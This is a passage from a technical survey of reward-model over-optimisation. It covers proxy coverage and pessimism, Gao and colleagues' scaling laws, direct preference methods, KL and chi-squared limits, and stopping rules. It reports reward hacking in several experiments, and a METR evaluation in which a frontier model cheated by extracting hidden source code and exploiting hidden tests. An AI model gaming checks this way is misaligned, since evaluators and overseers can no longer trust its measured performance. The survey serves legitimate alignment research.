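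Kwa and colleagues' positive result also does not match experiments in which hard optimisation lowers the target even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the target are not independent, perhaps because policies that exploit errors also produce text with features people dislike.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability the data distribution gives to the responses that a policy produces. As in the bound for a uniformly accurate proxy, the proxy can cause regret by overrating the policy that the optimiser returns or by underrating $\pi^*$, the best policy for the target. Overrating is harder to control because the optimiser selects policies with high proxy scores, including policies whose responses the data barely cover. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023)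 proves that the standard method can fail for this reason even when the data cover the best response well.

The example has four possible responses and two relevant features, labelled length and sources here for illustration. The true reward subtracts 1 for length and adds 0.1 for sources.

| Response | Long? | Cites sources? | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
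| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in sources. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about length. Noisy annotators choose the worse response in that comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the standard method (maximum likelihood) gives length a positive weight. An optimiser then chooses response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1 compared with response 4.

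Zhu and colleagues prove that expected regret is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. When $n$ is large, it is about 0.27. But the learned reward would predict preferences in new comparisons from the same source almost as well as the true reward, because nearly all of those comparisons are between responses 1 and 2.

A pessimistic version subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward. The margin for sources shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ as comparisons accumulate, but the margin for length doesn't shrink, since it always depends on one comparison. Responses 1 and 2 therefore get low pessimistic scores, and with enough data the optimiser chooses response 4. The data cover response 4, even though nobody compared it with anything, because it differs from response 3 in the same way that response 1 differs from response 2.

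In general, the pessimistic score is unlikely to overrate any policy, so the bound on regret depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. For $d$ features and failure probability $\delta$, Zhu and colleagues bound regret by

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\times(\text{coverage factor of }\pi^*),$$

leaving out a small regularisation term. The coverage factor is large when the best response depends on features that the comparisons rarely vary, and $\gamma$ becomes exponentially small as the possible range of rewards grows. They also prove that, up to a constant, no method can have a better worst-case guarantee in this setting for large enough $n$ and $d$.

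The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that annotators choose according to the standard preference model. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound includes a term that no amount of data eliminates. Zhu and colleagues also note that developers may not be able to run the method directly on a neural network, which needs another way to detect unfamiliar responses. If the network could not distinguish the bad responses in the one-in-10,000 example from ordinary ones, it would not lower their scores.

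Some evidence suggests that approximate pessimism can work. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but policies trained after pessimistic fine-tuning of the reward model did better without one. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also attributes over-optimisation to poor coverage, and argues that a KL penalty isn't enough to fix it.

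### Changing the policy, the selection or the prompt

Optimisers can exploit a reward model's errors by retraining the language model, by selecting among its outputs or by rewriting its prompt. Wahi compares these options in an exact calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies:

| Output | Starting probability | Target | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
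| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A badly overrates two outputs, but they are rare, so its average absolute error at the start is only 0.05. Proxy B overrates the most common output, which gives it an average absolute error of 0.46. An ordinary test would easily detect proxy B's error but might miss proxy A's.

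The calculation represents each kind of optimisation with a simple formula:

- Changing the policy multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda P}$, where $P$ is its proxy score, and then rescales. The strength $\lambda$ goes up to 20.
- Selection is best-of-$n$, with up to 4,096 samples.
- Changing the prompt multiplies the probabilities by $e^{tf}$, where $f$ is $-1$, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for the five outputs. The optimiser can choose only $t$, between $-2$ and 2.

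The average target value starts at 0.31. Wahi's inputs give these results:

| Method | Proxy A, highest target value | Proxy A, final target value | Proxy B, final target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Changing the prompt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, moderate optimisation helps because it moves probability from the useless output 1 to the good output 3. Stronger optimisation favours outputs 4 and 5. With selection, the target score peaks at $n=8$. By $n=100$, the proxy score has risen from 0.78 to 0.95, but the target score has fallen from 0.68 to 0.29, below its starting value.

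The prompt does well on proxy A because its formula can't put all the probability on output 5. The same restriction gives little protection on proxy B, because the overrated output is already common and a negative $t$ makes it more common. On both proxies, changing the policy ends with a higher target value than selection does, but only because Wahi stops at $\lambda=20$. With more pressure, it would approach the results of selection. The prompt formula is also only a stand-in for real prompts, so the calculation can't show whether they are safer than retraining.

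Moving further from the starting policy does not always increase the error. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0, where the proxy wrongly scores one of them at 1. Moving 0.28 nats away from that output reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15, while moving just 0.013 nats towards it raises the error to 0.40.

For prompts, even the distance is hard to control. Developers can limit how many words they change, but a one-line instruction can alter behaviour greatly, so limiting edits doesn't limit the KL divergence that the bounds depend on. In a production system that Wahi describes, one prompt change raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

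## How does true performance change as a reward model is optimised harder?

The bounds in the previous section limit how far a proxy's error can grow as a policy moves away from its starting point. Finding out how much it grows in practice requires measuring the target too, and paying people to judge every response is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human judges, with its score, the gold reward, standing in for the target. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preference labels, optimised against them, and tracked both scores. Both rose at first, but later the gold reward fell while the proxy score kept rising, which is over-optimisation.

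### The gold-reward experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of responses, marked the response with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred, and held out 10% for validation. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or reinforcement learning. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged 0, and rescaled the gold reward so one unit was one standard deviation.

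Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ be the distance from the starting policy. The gold reward followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gain and $\beta$ determines how soon the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, so the fit alone is modest evidence for them. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support, because they chose it after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then accurately predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope at zero is infinite.

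### Where the curves peak

For best-of-$n$, the gold reward has slope $\alpha-2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, with a value of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. It returns to its starting level at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats.

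For reinforcement learning, the slope of true performance is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so performance peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting level at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. The KL divergence, $d^2$, is always $e^2\approx7.4$ times as large at the second point as at the first. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the gain peaks at about 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats.

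To see what these distances mean for best-of-$n$, we need the KL divergence as a function of $n$. Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let $u$ be the fraction of responses that score below a given one. Under the starting policy $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(nu^{n-1})\big]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

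(If responses can tie or repeat, this is an upper limit.) With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$ again, the curve gives:

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 1.02 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

The gold reward has a broad peak, changing by less than 0.1 between 100 and 60,000 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 200 billion samples, which is more than anyone would draw. Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples.

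### What changes the curve

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. A proxy that guesses at random has a validation loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons lowered this to 0.686, training four times on the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

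The 6-billion-parameter policy started with higher true performance than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. It did not over-optimise faster, since true performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

A KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy score reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but made no measurable difference to the gold reward there. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ for the same gain.

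Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. With equal variances this is half a point, which is wasteful but never negative. Gao and colleagues mostly blame responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

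### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Some methods train the language model directly on recorded preferences. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measuring each probability against the reference policy's. These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but the problem may remain.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The team trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a similar method, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs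 with looser limits on KL often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Over-optimisation was worst in small models, while the largest showed little or none under IPO.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fitted about equally well, so we can't tell from this experiment which formula is right.

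These methods still have a proxy, since the change in a response's log-probability acts as an implicit reward. Among models of the same size, this reward's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had no clear relation to win rate. This is an example of the problem described in the previous section.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that online versions of direct alignment algorithms also over-optimise, although they perform better for a given KL divergence. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025) varied the amount of preference data for a model that generates movements. With very little data, performance fell as the model moved away from its reference. With more data, performance was better at the same distance,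 but it still fell eventually as the model moved further away.

### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one based on a simple selection problem. Each possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability $p$. The starting policy chooses among relevant responses without knowing their rewards, and the designer gets $M$ comparisons between pairs chosen in advance. If the optimised policy moves at most $K$ nats, its expected gain $\Delta$ satisfies

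$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is the change-of-measure bound from the previous section, applied to the reward itself instead of the proxy's error. The limit from $M$ has a different origin. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. All other responses are worth the average as far as anyone can tell. The expected gain is therefore at most $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, where $Z$ is the lead of the best relevant response in the data over the average, or zero if none is above average. For any $t>0$,

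$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]}\le\mathbb{E}[e^{tZ}]\le1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\le(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The middle step replaces the largest of several positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms, dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that minimises the bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

Suppose one response in 100 is relevant and $K$ is large enough not to matter:

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain |
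|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.47σ |
| 10,000 | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 3.90σ |
| 200,000 | 4.07σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.45σ |

Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the limit by 0.17σ, or about 4%. It would take about 800 trillion comparisons to double the limit. With 100,000 comparisons, increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 nats doesn't raise the limit, which is relevant to choosing a KL budget.

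Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain grows at the same rate as the limit. Their proxy is the expected gold reward given the data, so it is right on average about whatever the policy selects, and optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The theory explains why the gold reward rises early and then levels off, but the later fall requires a worse proxy.

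The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Each proxy was trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons each. Its peak gold reward was then measured on 128 new prompts, using best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192. When fitted to these peaks, the formula $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. According to this formula, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons contributed less than 10% of the increase in peak gold reward between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

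The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), and with noisy labels it fitted very slightly better. Across this range, each curve is nearly a linear function of the other, so they would diverge clearly only with much more data. If the two are matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, another thousandfold increase would add 85% of the growth so far under the formula and 111% under $\log M$.

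The number of prompts also grew with the data, from two to 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. The gold rewards for the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined didn't follow a bell curve, so the formula seems to work even when the assumptions used to derive it don't hold.

### Does true performance always fall?

Coding tasks allow a cleaner measurement, because running a program shows whether it works. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) used best-of-$n$ to choose short programs written in a language with six operations. A program's true score was the share of eight test cases it passed. A learned verifier scored programs using only their length and which operations they contained.

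Selecting by execution raised the true score from 0.079 to 0.831 at $n=2{,}048$. With the learned verifier, the true score peaked near $n=512$ and then fell to 0.104, still slightly above the start. Execution was bound to do better because it selected on the true score itself. The fall under the learned verifier is more informative, but it only partly replicated. In a replication with about ten billion possible programs, the true score under a similarly shallow verifier was 0.191 at $n=256$ and 0.184 at $n=4{,}096$, which is closer to a plateau than a fall. Under a stronger learned verifier, it was still rising at $n=4{,}096$.

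Reinforcement learning produced a steeper collapse. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small language model on Python exercises against a fixed reward model. The proxy score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The average score on real tests reached 0.617 during training but ended at 0.063, as the model drifted towards useless completions of about 17 tokens. When they updated the reward model every 25 steps with test results for a tenth of the recent programs, the final test score was 0.397. These are single runs, and some of the decline may have nothing to do with the proxy, since even the model trained directly on test results dropped from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460.

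The effect of harder optimisation on true performance depends on whether the optimiser can reach the behaviour that the proxy overrates. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where they could calculate the true score exactly. A language model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and a program works out which features determined the decision. One proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalise citing irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps the proxy score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered.

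Other faulty proxies in the same experiment behaved differently. One rewarded only the correct decision, which the model nearly always gave already, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps and the true score barely moved. Another did not distinguish between certain related features, but training on it raised the true score to 0.844 in one run, close to the result of training on the exact score. The proxy that ignored irrelevant features did worse than the exact score in all ten replications, by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but how much worse varied too much to predict.

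*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the outcome can also depend on the initial share of wrongly accepted responses. Acceptance rose throughout the recorded training whether that share was 0.5 or 0.1, but correctness fell throughout in the first case and rose throughout in the second. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes cases where exploitation fails, recedes and later succeeds, so an early improvement doesn't rule out a later collapse.

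Training on open-ended tasks often uses a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong checker. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended. Part of the reason is that the weak checker became less reliable when it newly marked criteria as met. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later.

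*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

### What can these curves prove?

A fall in gold reward is enough to refute a general guarantee. Any claim that optimising a reward model trained on 90,000 accurate comparisons never does harm would have to hold when the gold model is the intended target, and Gao and colleagues' curves show that it doesn't. A rising curve can't establish such a guarantee, because it covers only the policies that one optimiser produced, up to the optimisation pressure that the experimenters applied.

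The curves are also averages over prompts. If nine prompts in ten gain 0.2 and the tenth loses 0.8, the average rises by 0.1. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-$n$ chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples the answer was a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 it was a tornado, at −0.34, and with 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.95 over the same range. The gold reward for this prompt fell and then recovered, although the average curve is smooth.

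The gold model is also flawed, since it scored the pothole above the sponge in the riddle. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold reward and what people want. Mahmoud and colleagues found such a gap even with the strong checker. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, so whether training had helped depended on which judges were taken to represent the target.

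Tests of frontier models have the same difficulty. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another its intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

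| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. They cover one model at one point in time, so they don't trace an over-optimisation curve or show that harder training caused the cheating. But estimates from the same attempts differ by a factor of at least 24, depending on whether success means passing the tests or solving the task within the rules.

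## What can be guaranteed if optimisation is limited?

When target performance rises before it falls, an obvious response is to optimise less. Several methods do this, which lowers the proxy score but provably limits how poor target performance can be. Each requires the designers to supply a number that describes how far the proxy can be trusted.

### Stopping at the edge

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in three ways, and its starting policy gives each response with equal probability.

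| Response | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.9 | 1 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.5 |

A policy here is three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same response. In larger environments, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so a reward is a direction in this space: return rises fastest along it and stays constant at right angles to it.

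Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this picture in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why the target rises and then falls. They consider steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest, and expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path. Inside the polytope, steepest ascent follows the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90° from the target's direction, the target rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the target.

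In the example, the angle between proxy and target is about 35°. The path runs from the centre of the triangle to the edge where blank responses have probability zero. At that point, the policy gives the good response 47% of the time and the padded one 53%, and the target has risen from 0.50 to 0.74. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace good responses with padded ones, which brings the target back down to 0.50.

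Now suppose the designers know only that the angle between proxy and target is at most $\theta$, which is less than 90°. If the next step is at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction, it could be at an angle of up to $\varphi+\theta$ to the target's. The target can fall only if this exceeds 90°, which is equivalent to $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The optimiser should therefore stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\text{distance moved}}<\sin\theta\;\|P\|,$$

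where $\|P\|$ is the gain per unit of distance in the proxy's own direction. With $\theta=35°$, the threshold in the example is 0.45. The path gains 0.78 per unit on the way to the edge and only 0.07 along it, so the rule stops the optimiser at the edge.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. This makes the rule's stopping point the best one on the path for the worst target within the angle. (Their pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the result it implements has it right.)

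They tested the idea in small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. For each environment they drew a target reward and a second random reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies of varying quality. Across 30,400 data points, the target reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased in 19.3% of experiments. This share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often real proxies fail.

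The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. About four-fifths of the experiments had no fall to prevent.

The guarantee also fails if the bound on the angle is too low. In the chatbot example, any bound between 6° and 90° stops the optimiser at the edge. With a bound of 5°, the threshold drops to 0.068, just below the gain of 0.071 along the edge, so the optimiser continues until every response is padded. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong bound can be as bad as no rule. They suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the target. But their angle is a STARC measure, and we saw earlier that estimates of such measures can be far off in continuous environments.

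Sometimes the rule prevents the optimiser from starting. In the earlier example with options a, b and c, the angle is about 111°, so no bound below 90° is valid. Yet full optimisation would have found a, the best option.

### Limiting the distance from the reference policy

Developers of language models more often limit how far the policy moves than the direction it moves in. The bound on the proxy's error from the section on test data turns such a limit into a guarantee. If the error is sub-Gaussian with scale $\sigma$, then

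$$\text{target gain}\ge\text{proxy gain}-\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Developers can calculate the right-hand side during training and keep the model version with the highest value. With $\sigma=0.1$, a policy that has gained 0.5 on the proxy after moving 6.25 nats has gained at least 0.15 on the target. The weak point is $\sigma$, because it depends on rare large errors that a test may miss.

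A penalty on the chi-squared divergence controls rare errors more tightly than a KL penalty. A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ leads to a policy that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{P/\beta}$ and then rescales. With a chi-squared penalty of weight $\lambda$, the multiplier is

$$1+\frac{P-\bar P}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar P$ is the average score under the reference policy (this holds while the multiplier is positive for every response). The first multiplier grows exponentially with the score and the second grows linearly.

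Suppose the model gives a worthless response once in 10,000 attempts, and the proxy scores that response 1. Half of its other responses are worth 0.4 and half are worth 0.6, and the proxy scores these correctly. We set the strength of each penalty so that the optimised policy gives the 0.6 responses 99 times as often as the 0.4 responses. With the KL penalty, 66% of all responses are then worthless, and the average target value drops from 0.50 to 0.20. With the chi-squared penalty, only 0.06% are worthless, and the average rises to 0.60. If the ratio is 3 to 1 instead, both penalties keep the worthless share below 0.2%, so the choice of penalty matters mainly when optimisation is strong.

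*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* adds a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation with a one-line change to the training objective. Its theorem bounds the number of comparisons the method needs to do about as well as another policy. As with Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method, the only coverage that affects this bound is that of the other policy, measured here by $1+\chi^2$. The trained model is therefore never much worse than the reference policy. The guarantee assumes that annotators follow the standard preference model, and the paper proves that no method can offer the same guarantee for general preferences.

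Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$, in line with their scaling law. In the earlier example, where one response in 100 is relevant, the budget would rise from 7.6 nats for 100,000 comparisons to 9.9 nats for a million. For best-of-$n$, $n$ can therefore grow in proportion to $M$, from about 5,400 to about 54,000.

This is a guide to where extra optimisation stops being useful, but it doesn't prove that optimising less is safe. The experiments support the budget rule only indirectly, because they fitted the height of the peak in gold reward rather than the divergence at which it occurs. The bounds also leave a wide range in practice. Aouad and colleagues' construction for showing that the gain is achievable stops improving at $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ nats, where $p$ is the share of relevant responses. This is only 1.5 nats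 for 100,000 comparisons. Nobody knows $p$ for a real model, and a value ten times smaller would lower the recommended budget by 2.3 nats.

### Proxies that correlate with the target

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the target is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They base their guarantee on this correlation, which designers could measure by sampling. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other states and actions.

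We can derive their theorem in a few lines. Rescale the proxy and the target so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results $p$ and $t$. Then $p=rt+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,u$, where $u$ is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the target. Let $w$ be the factor by which optimisation changes the frequency of each state and action, and let $G_P$ and $G_T$ be the gains in standard deviations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

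$$G_P=r\,G_T+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(w-1)u]\le r\,G_T+\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2},$$

and therefore

$$G_T\ge\frac{1}{r}\Big(G_P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

If $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=1$, the target must have improved whenever the proxy gain is more than 0.6 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is 0.9, the target gain must be at least 0.375. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy with a positive lower bound on target gain, but developers can check whether it has.

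The divergence has to be between occupancy measures, because small changes in behaviour can add up. In one environment, Laidlaw and colleagues simulate a diabetes patient, with a proxy that puts weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee a gain in the target.

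They compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the median target value over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
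| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The occupancy penalty helped most in the glucose task, where the KL penalty on actions did not help. The chatbot's exchanges end after one response, so penalising actions is equivalent to penalising occupancy. In that task, the advantage of the chi-squared penalty (0.13) was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty (0.27).

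These results show that a good penalty weight exists, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the target to find it. The weight recommended in their theorem is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so calculating it requires knowing $r$. The divergence is also an estimate, because the values of $w$ come from a second neural network trained to tell the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's.

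### Planning for the worst target

The bound can be made exact. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every target that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and look for the policy that does best on the worst of them. This time we split the target, $t=rp+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,v$, where $v$ is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst case is the $v$ that most opposes the policy's changes, which gives

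$$G_T\ge r\,G_P-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-G_P^2)}.$$

With $r=0.8$, $\chi^2=1$ and $G_P=0.9$, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.46, compared with 0.375 under the old one. Both bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new one guarantees larger gains but doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policy.

In the chatbot example, the correlation between the proxy and the real target under the starting policy is 0.82, the cosine of the 35° angle. Exactly two targets have this correlation with the proxy and the same mean and spread as the real target. One is the real target itself, and the other assigns values of 0.06, 0.40 and 1.04 to the blank, good and padded responses.

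| Policy | Real target | Alternative target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 47% good, 53% padded | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Always good | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Always padded | 0.50 | 1.04 |

Robust optimisation chooses the second policy, the same one the stopping rule reached. It gives up the best policy because designers who know only the proxy and the correlation can't rule out that people want padding. To do better, they would need to learn more about the target, and here one comparison between a good and a padded response would be enough.

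Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. It had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and was competitive on the actual target. A variant that assumes the target is a weighted sum of known features did best when the worst case was restricted to those features, but its performance fell when the target used features missing from training.

The worst-case figures mean little for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation doesn't cover it and the target can be arbitrarily bad there. Liu and colleagues left trajectories with such behaviour out of their averages and reported separately how often they occurred. They found that the estimating network in the original method had too little training, which let policies drift into such behaviour. In two environments the network flagged no such trajectories, but they couldn't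 rule out that it had missed rare ones.

They also had no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one whose policy had the best expected worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm, but the guarantee holds only if the real target has the chosen correlation.

### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

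Pessimistic methods put the caution into the score. Suppose $L(\pi)$ is a score that never exceeds the true value $J_T(\pi)$ for any policy. If $\hat\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $L$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the target, then

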